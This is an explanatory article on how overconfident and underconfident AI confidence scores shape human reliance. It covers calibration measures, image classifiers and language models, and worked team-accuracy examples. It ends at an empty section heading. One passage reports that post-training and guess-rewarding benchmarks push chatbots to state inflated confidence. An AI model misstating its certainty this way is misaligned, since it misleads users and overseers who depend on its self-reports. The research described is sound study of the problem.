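# How Overconfident and Underconfident AI Confidence Scores Affect Human Reliance

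## What makes a confidence score overconfident or underconfident?

Many AI systems display a confidence score beside each answer, a percentage meant to give the probability that the answer is correct. An image classifier produces this number as it chooses a label. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes two main ways to get a score from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers can prompt the model to state how sure it is, or they can calculate a score from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Users treat the score as a guide to whether they should follow the answer. A user who takes the scores at face value will accept too many wrong answers if the scores are too high, and reject too many right ones if they are too low.

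In most research on this problem, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and confidence score, then either keeps their own answer or switches to the AI's. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's choice of city, with its confidence shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar. The researchers did not use a real classifier. They fixed every AI answer and score beforehand so they could vary the scores while keeping the AI's accuracy the same.

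In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found this two-step order in 20 of them. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything.

### Calibration

Scores are calibrated when they agree with outcomes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate this with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8: 80 of them should turn out correct. If Ŷ stands for the AI's answer, Y for the true one and P̂ for the score, their formal condition is

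$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated when a share p of the answers shown with a score of p are correct. The AI is overconfident when its scores are higher than the share of its answers that are correct, and underconfident (Li and colleagues write "unconfident") when they are lower. "Miscalibrated" describes both cases.

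A single answer is either right or wrong, so, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) points out, researchers have to estimate accuracy over groups of answers. Overconfidence and underconfidence therefore describe groups of answers, and one confident error proves very little. A calibrated AI gets, on average, one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong. In a run of 20 such answers, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 64%, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. The exception is a score of 100%, at which a perfectly calibrated AI makes no errors.

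Whether an AI is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on which cases are counted. Suppose an AI shows 80% confidence on each of 100 photographs and gets 80 right, so it is calibrated overall. Half the photographs are of New York and half are of Chicago, and the AI gets 45 of the New York photographs and 35 of the Chicago ones right. It is then underconfident on New York (90% right) and overconfident on Chicago (70% right), so someone who sorts only photographs of Chicago is using an overconfident AI. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, define calibration with respect to a stated set of cases. They show that scores calibrated on average may be miscalibrated within part of the set, for instance among the cases on which the person has a particular level of confidence.

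Experimenters often use a coarser test and compare the mean score with the accuracy. In the city experiment, the AI was right on 70% of the photographs for every participant. Its scores averaged 60% in the underconfident version, 70% in the calibrated one and 80% in the overconfident one, with individual scores varying by up to 15 points from the average. This is a reasonable way to create a clear contrast, but matching averages do not guarantee that the answers shown at 80% were right 80% of the time. An AI could show 90% on half of its answers and 50% on the other half, and be right on 70% of each half. Its mean score would equal its accuracy of 70%, but every score would be off by 20 points.

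A reliability diagram shows such a case. An analyst sorts the answers by score into bins, for example ten bins each 10 points wide, and plots one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence (the score exceeds the accuracy), and a point above it indicates underconfidence. The AI in the last example would have one point below the diagonal, at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and another above it, at 50% confidence and 70% accuracy. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands.

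### Expected calibration error

For a single number, researchers most commonly use the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, M the number of bins and |Bₘ| the number of answers in bin m, while acc and conf are the share of right answers and the average score in that bin. Take an AI that shows 90% on 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% on another 50, of which 50% are right. Each bin holds half of the answers, so

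$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.5\times|0.70-0.90|+0.5\times|0.50-0.60|=0.10+0.05=0.15.$$

On average, the scores miss by 15 percentage points. Because the formula takes absolute values, an AI whose scores were too low by the same amounts would also get an ECE of 0.15. ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, which matters as much for human reliance as the size of the error.

ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten bins and twenty. The model gave most of its answers one of a few scores, such as 90, 95 or 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly could put many answers in a different bin. In a wide bin, scores that are too high can also cancel out scores that are too low. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring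 Calibration* (2026) therefore warns that the binned estimate is biased and can miss some forms of miscalibration. Small differences in ECE between two papers that used different bins are thus hardly worth interpreting.

### Calibration is not discrimination

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which answers to follow. For example, two AIs might each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

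Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and shows 70% confidence on every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but the user can't tell from the score which 30 answers to doubt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists among the basic deficiencies of ECE that a model gets a perfect result by always predicting the overall rate. High accuracy makes the problem harder to notice. An AI that is right 95% of the time and shows 97% on every answer has an ECE of only 0.02, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) calls such values deceptively low.

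The second AI shows 95% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one. Its mean score is 92% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident. Its ECE is 0.29 with ten equal bins, but 0.22 with five, because both scores then fall into the same bin. But a user who had worked out the pattern would know which answers to reject. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme example, with scores of 100% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones.

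The second AI has discrimination, which the first lacks. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the scores' level. Psychologists call the same property "metacognitive sensitivity", and some forecasting researchers call it "resolution". A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the first AI has an AUC of 0.5, the value for chance, and the second has an AUC of 1. Steyvers and Peters give an AUC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, on multiple-choice questions.

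Calibration and discrimination also need different repairs. If someone relabelled the second AI's 95% as 100% and its 85% as 0%, it would be calibrated and would discriminate as well as before. Relabelling can't help the first AI discriminate, because it has only one label to change. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out more generally in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often correct calibration after training by rescaling the scores, for example with temperature scaling, whereas better discrimination typically requires changing the model's architecture or training.

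Calibration can also change while discrimination stays fixed. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) describes an experiment with AIs built this way, each of which was right half of the time. The overconfident version typically gave a score of about 88% to a right answer and 50% to a wrong one, while the underconfident version typically gave about 50% and 12%. (The paper gives these values as log-odds.) The separation is the same in both, so an ideal observer could judge whether either AI's answers were right with 97% accuracy, using a cut-off of 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. A score of 50% therefore suggests a wrong answer from the overconfident AI but a right answer from the underconfident one. Users can know which it suggests only if they have learned how the AI tends to score its answers or someone has told them.

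### Over-reliance, under-reliance and accuracy gain

Those definitions concern the AI. The basic terms for the person's behaviour are over-reliance, which means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis separate these behaviours from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire, since a person may trust a system and still overrule it, or follow it only because nothing better is available.

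Terminology varies considerably between papers. Li and colleagues call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", while other papers call under-reliance "conservatism bias". "Automation bias" has the least consistent meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for a general tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) uses it as a synonym for over-reliance. In the technology dominance framework, it refers to a specific odds ratio.

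Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, line up three naming schemes according to whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are right. These are the rows that matter most here:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional name | "Appropriateness" name | "Dominance" name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
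| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | (no name) | detrimental reliance |

"Beneficial over-reliance" in the last column is a success, because the person dropped a wrong answer for a right one. The schemes differ most in the bottom row, where a person has already chosen the wrong city and the AI then agrees. The advice changed nothing, but the traditional scheme still counts this as over-reliance, while the appropriateness scheme leaves it out.

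An invented example shows how much the choice of count can matter. A participant sorts 30 photographs by city and at first gets 20 right, while the AI gets 21 right. The AI is wrong on 7 of the 20 photographs the participant got right, and right on 8 of the 10 the participant got wrong. On the other 2, both give the same wrong city. After seeing the AI's advice, the participant switches to its wrong answer on 2 of the 7 and to its right answer on 5 of the 8, and changes nothing else. The traditional count includes the 2 shared errors, so the participant followed wrong advice in 4 of 9 cases, or 44%. Counting only the cases in which the participant started out right gives 2 of 7, or 29%.

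The appropriateness scheme uses the complements of such rates, so higher values are better. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps when the advice is wrong (5 of 7, or 71%), and relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects when the advice is right (5 of 8, or 63%).

A percentage for over-reliance or under-reliance means little without its denominator. Li and colleagues describe their disuse rate as the percentage of tasks on which the participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer. But the AI was right on only 70% of the tasks, and every group average they report is above 70%, so the denominator must include only some of the tasks. Comparisons between groups in that study are still informative, but its rates should not be compared with those of other studies.

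Accuracy gain has no such difficulty. It is the person's accuracy after seeing the AI's advice minus their accuracy before it (Li and colleagues call it "accuracy increase"). The participant in the example went from 20 right answers to 23, a gain of 10 percentage points. Making all 8 available corrections and keeping all 7 right answers that the AI disagreed with would have produced a gain of about 27 points, so the 2 cases of over-reliance and the 3 missed corrections together lowered the gain by about 17 points. The gain alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. A participant who made 5 corrections and abandoned 5 right answers would have a gain of zero, the same as one who ignored the AI.

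## Are the scores of real AI systems too high or too low?

AI systems produce confidence scores in three main ways, and each kind of score can drift from accuracy for a different reason.

An image classifier calculates one number, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here zₖ is the logit for label k. The classifier picks the label with the largest p, and that p is the confidence score. In the city task, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for New York, Chicago and San Francisco give New York a score of 67%. Doubling all three logits keeps the same answer but raises the score to 87%. Training can therefore push scores up or down without changing how often the classifier is right.

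A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of the token "A", "B" and so on as the score. For longer answers, they combine the probabilities of all the tokens, for instance with a geometric mean. But these probabilities measure how likely the text is to come next, and likely text can be false. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that once a model has written out its reasoning and concluded that the answer should be C, that written conclusion also distorts the probability of the token "C", whether or not C is correct.

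The third way is to ask the model for a percentage, which it generates as text like any other reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a different kind of model, points out that a language model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. The percentages do look imitated. On one test, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, as people's estimates tend to be, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined.

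### Image classifiers went from overconfident to underconfident

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, then a leading type of image classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. The ResNet's average score was well above its accuracy. Most of the other networks they tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

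To look for causes, they varied the design of the networks. ECE rose when they added layers, made the layers wider, used batch normalization (a technique that steadies training by rescaling the signals inside the network), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim to have proved causation, but they offered an explanation. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. Once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising those probabilities towards 1, and a large network has the capacity to do this. On new images the network is right less often, but its scores stay high. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them rose, which means the network labeled more images correctly but its probabilities got worse.

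*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, to see whether more accurate classifiers were worse calibrated, as had seemed likely. Some of the newest families, including the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Model size did not explain the improvement, since the larger models in most families were slightly worse calibrated. The amount of training data did not explain it either, since increasing it from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on the calibration of one ResNet-based family. Minderer and colleagues suspected the architecture, because the two best-calibrated families do not use convolutions, the local filters on which a ResNet relies.

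But some newer classifiers have scores that are too low. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reported that many leading models, including Vision Transformers, tended to be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same in three newer designs: ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of ImageNet photographs, with an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8%, with an ECE of 0.038. In 2017, Guo and colleagues had reported an ECE of about 0.06 for two networks on ImageNet, whose scores were too high. ConvNeXt's scores were probably further off, though the two papers binned their scores differently. The newer designs differ from the older ones in architecture, training data and regularization (methods, such as weight decay, that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). The comparison can't show which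 of these lowered the scores.

Developers can also cause underconfidence by correcting for overconfidence the model does not have. Many calibration techniques lower the scores on the assumption that they are too high, and *Two Sides of Miscalibration* found that this can make an underconfident model even less confident.

None of these results carries over safely to medicine. On four sets of biomedical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. A hospital that chose a classifier for its calibration on web photographs might miss one that is better calibrated on medical images.

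### Language models claim too much on hard questions

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The nine-point figure is an average, and the results depended strongly on how difficult the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, of which they solved 59%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did much better, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

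These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, that varies only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age, then guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, which makes scores too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B adjusted their confidence to difficulty even less than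 people do.

Newer models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, the recall of single words from books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 55% of the questions correctly, and most of its scores were either near 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable facts, the strongest models typically gave 25% confidence, the chance rate for four options, although they guessed right more often than that.

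These mostly modest errors become very large on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, according to the paper that introduced the test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The test's root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, reports on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page (2025) that the first models it tested were right less than 10% of the time and had errors above 80 points. Errors that large must be mostly overconfidence, because confidence can't fall 80 points below an accuracy of 10%.

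By August 2025 the best accuracy on the leaderboard was 25.3%, with an error of 50 points. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) gives that accuracy as GPT-5's. A wiki article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's later figures, from February 2026. Three models appear in both tests, though not necessarily with the same settings:

| Model | Accuracy, ConfidenceBench | ECE, ConfidenceBench | Accuracy, Humanity's Last Exam | RMS error, Humanity's Last Exam |
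|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 25.3% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 34.4% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 45.9% | 0.50 |

The same model can be close to calibrated on one test and severely overconfident on another. The two error measures are not interchangeable, but the difference in formula alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Humanity's Last Exam may exaggerate the problem for two reasons. First, its organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Even a calibrated model will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, although this matters less for models released after the selection. Second, some of the official answers were wrong. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points on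 the full test, which is still very large, and from 74 to 45 on the part that had needed revision. Some of the model's confident answers had been marked wrong because of faults in the exam.

A more recent model was also overconfident in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. For the 87 conjectures left after exclusions, the stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the model settled nine (10.3%), giving an ECE of 0.513. Some of this gap comes from the design, because letting the model choose its own problems favours the ones it overrates. The probabilities were also forecasts made before an attempt, which differ from scores shown beside a finished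 answer. They still partly distinguished the conjectures the model settled from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.714. The model settled three of the eight conjectures it had rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it had rated below 60%.

### Post-training raises the scores

Much of a chatbot's overconfidence appears late in its training. Developers first train a base model to continue text, and its token probabilities tend to be fairly well calibrated. They then post-train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which makes those probabilities less well calibrated.

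*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six openly available models on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Post-training improved accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format that users normally see raised it to 0.22. This final figure varied greatly between models, with 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

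In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers given a probability of 95% or more, the errors that would mislead a user most. On about 22,000 factual questions, post-training multiplied these errors by 10 to 35 in five pairs of models. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, they rose from 56 to 560, and ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264. The model's accuracy also fell by ten points on these questions, so higher confidence explains only part of the wider gap between confidence and accuracy. But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation either, because calibration also worsened in the MMLU experiment, where accuracy rose.

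Overconfidence probably comes from what developers reward. Much post-training uses human ratings of answers, and Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer assured answers, models will learn to sound assured. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model tuned to score well does better by guessing. The post-training method also matters. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), models had an average ECE of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct answers, and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

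Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence in an answer to a question averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own reply than when the same answer was presented as something the user had written. Chatbots usually rate their own answers, which is the condition that produced the higher scores.

It's unclear whether stated percentages are better or worse than token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found the stated percentages slightly better calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama models. In the MMLU study, all six post-trained models did worse with percentages than with the probability they gave to the word "true" when asked whether an answer was correct. But that study asked about all four options for each question, three of them wrong, so its results also reflect overconfidence in answers the model would never have chosen.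 Stated confidence is more clearly unreliable in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Longer reasoning has mixed effects

Many recent systems are "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models. The reasoning models' mean confidence of 53.5% nearly matched their accuracy of 54.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident. The chat models were overconfident, with a mean confidence of 66.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%. However, the reasoning models also tended to be larger, so the intermediate steps may not explain their better calibration.

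Giving the same model more time to reason is a cleaner test, but the results conflict. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, but letting them search for evidence helped a great deal. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that ECE rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude between low and high reasoning. That analysis included only questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Because accuracy on those questions is always zero, any rise in confidence increases ECE. The result does not cover questions where more reasoning leads to the right answer.

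*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several correct solutions. Long reasoning lowered confidence as the tasks grew harder, while short reasoning left it high. ConfidenceBench shows that reasoning effort has little effect on ECE in either direction. GPT-5's ECE was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high, and these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) observed confidence rising faster than accuracy in small models on trick questions, but explicitly does not claim that this is a general law. A long visible chain of reasoning is therefore not a good reason to trust the confidence score that follows it.

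### Calibration can fail after deployment

Developers measure calibration on the data they have, but users apply the system to new cases, such as blurred photos or images from a different hospital scanner. Accuracy usually drops in such cases, and confidence scores tend to drop less.

Hekler and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs altered in 19 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The older classifiers went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the same shift toward overconfidence brought their scores closer to their accuracy, and their ECE fell. On a fresh collection of unaltered photographs, ECE also rose for older models, by 0.016 to 0.051, and fell for newer ones, by 0.022 to 0.037. The newer models' calibration improved because two errors cancelled out, which a developer shouldn't count on.

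Correcting the scores beforehand removes this accidental protection. Rescaling the newer models' scores helped most on ordinary photographs, where it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But on badly degraded images, it made EVA's calibration worse, by 0.034 at the highest severity. Minderer and colleagues are more optimistic about shifts of this kind. They found that calibration decayed more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than in other model families, and more slowly in larger models than in smaller ones.

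### Which direction are users likely to meet?

When a chatbot answers a hard question and gives its confidence as a percentage, that percentage is probably too high. Several kinds of test on many models support this. People often consult an AI because a question is hard for them, but the same question may be easy for the model, and on easy questions the score is more likely to be too low. Recent image classifiers may also give scores that are too low, at least on pictures like those they were trained on.

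Almost all of these figures come from benchmarks, whose mix of easy and hard questions may be very different from what users ask, so they can't show the average error in everyday use. The choice between two leading models can also matter more than any general tendency. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) had two leading models read the same police crash reports and estimate the probability that each report described certain features. One model had a calibration error of 0.0027, and the other's was about ten times as large.

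## Why would a wrong score make the team less accurate?

Whether a miscalibrated score makes the team less accurate depends on how the person uses it. The team is the person plus the AI, and its accuracy is the share of the person's final answers that are right. In the simplest model, a person answers correctly with probability h, treats the AI's score as the probability that the AI is right, and follows the AI whenever the score is higher than h. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this rule to study which AI makes the best partner.

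The rule makes sense if the scores are true. Take a question with two options, and let a be the AI's accuracy on questions of that kind. If the person and the AI agree, there is nothing to decide. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the person's being wrong tells us nothing about whether the AI is wrong. The AI alone is then right with probability a(1−h), and the person alone with probability h(1−a). By Bayes' rule,

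$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement})=\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}$$

The AI is right in more than half of its disagreements with the person exactly when a(1−h) > h(1−a), where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. This simplifies to a > h. If the person is right 65% of the time and the AI 85%, the AI is right in 75% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 55% of the time, it is right in 40% of them.

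If a is larger than h, the AI alone is right more often than the person alone is, even when their errors aren't independent, because questions that both get right add equally to a and to h. Independence affects only the ratio between the two rates.

### A worked example

Suppose a person is right on 65% of questions, whether they are easy or hard for the AI. The AI is right on 85% of the questions that are easy for it and 55% of those that are hard, and there are equally many of each. With accurate confidence scores, the person follows the AI on the easy questions and keeps their own answer on the hard ones, so the team is right on (85 + 65)/2 = 75%. That is 10 points higher than the person's accuracy alone and 5 points higher than the AI's 70%.

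| Scores | Shown on easy questions | Shown on hard questions | The person follows the AI on | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 85% | 55% | easy questions | 75% |
| 5 points too high | 90% | 60% | easy questions | 75% |
| 15 points too high | 100% | 70% | everything | 70% |
| 25 points too low | 60% | 30% | nothing | 65% |

(A classifier choosing between two options would not show 30% for its choice, but a language model asked for a percentage could.)

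The 5-point error is harmless because it moves neither score across the person's 65% threshold. An exaggeration does harm only if it exceeds 10 points, which lifts the hard questions over that threshold, and an understatement only if it exceeds 20. The same pattern appears in medical statistics, where *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the treatment threshold.

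This is also why ECE is a poor measure of how much accuracy the team loses. The three wrong sets of scores have ECEs of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, and they lower the team's accuracy by 0, 5 and 10 points. An error of 15 points can change a decision only if the AI's true accuracy is within 15 points of the person's, so the wrong choice lowers accuracy on those questions by at most 15 points, and usually by less. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) therefore calls ECE a loose upper bound on the loss in decisions.

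Overconfidence and underconfidence can lower accuracy by different amounts. Here overconfidence lowers it by 5 points, because the person gives up a 10-point advantage over the AI on half of the questions. Underconfidence lowers it by 10 points, because the person misses a 20-point improvement on the other half. For a more skilled person, overconfidence would do more harm. Someone who is right 80% of the time reaches 82.5% with true scores. They would fall to 70% if exaggerated scores persuaded them to follow every AI answer, but would lose only 2.5 points if they followed none.

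That person would also do 10 points worse with the overconfident AI than with no AI. If the scores are all too low, someone who uses the threshold rule will at worst ignore the AI and be as accurate as they were without it, though this may still be less accurate than always following it, as in the last row of the table. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes the parallel in medicine, where overestimated risks can produce worse results than treating nobody, and underestimated risks can produce worse results than treating everybody.

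A user who knew the size of the shift could undo it. Subtracting 15 points from 100% and 70% gives 85% and 55%, and the team's accuracy returns to 75%. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines the harm of miscalibration as the largest improvement in payoff that anyone could get by calibrating the scores, over all decision tasks with bounded payoffs. In the example, correction recovers the whole loss. It would fail only if the shift destroyed information. If scores were 45 points too high and capped at 100%, for example, easy and hard questions would both show 100%.

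### Gradual trust

Few people seem to apply a sharp cut-off when deciding whether to trust an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), only 27% of the 90 participants who mentioned using the AI's confidence scores reported an explicit threshold below which they were likely to distrust the AI. Reliance also varies smoothly with people's confidence in themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) therefore replace part of the all-or-nothing rule with a probability. In their model, a person who feels unsure follows the AI more often if it has tended to agree with them when they felt sure.

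Suppose that in the worked example, a person who disagrees with the AI follows it half of the time when its score is 65%. Their chance of following it rises or falls by 2 percentage points with each point the score rises or falls, within the limits of 0% and 100%. With true scores, they follow the AI in 90% of disagreements on easy questions and 30% on hard ones.

| Scores | Team accuracy, sharp threshold | Team accuracy, gradual trust |
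|---|---|---|
| True | 75% | 72.5% |
| 5 points too high | 75% | 73% |
| 15 points too high | 70% | 72% |
| 25 points too low | 65% | 69% |

Large errors now reduce the team's accuracy much less, because they no longer change all the person's decisions at once. But accuracy is below 75% even with true scores, and even small errors now affect it. The 5-point exaggeration happens to help slightly, because this person was rejecting a tenth of the AI's corrections and objections on easy questions.

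People may also give an AI too little weight at every score. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, and answered again. With the worker's and the AI's evidence both expressed as log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), the paper estimated that workers gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. A person who applied that weight to a displayed score would need to see about 90%, not 65%, before giving up an answer they were 65% sure of. In the worked example, that person would ignore the AI even on the easy questions. The estimate may exaggerate people's distrust of scores, because the researchers measured the AI's reliability on each question from up to 50 repeated answers and the workers did not see that figure.

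The same study gives a reason to doubt that any rule based only on confidence describes people well. Kong and colleagues simulated a user who always chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's reliability. With GPT-4o, this user followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and answered 87.7% of questions correctly, while the real workers followed it in 70% and answered 85.1% correctly. With Llama, the simulated user was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. The workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, and they evidently learned more from that than from the two numbers.

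### Questions that are hard for both

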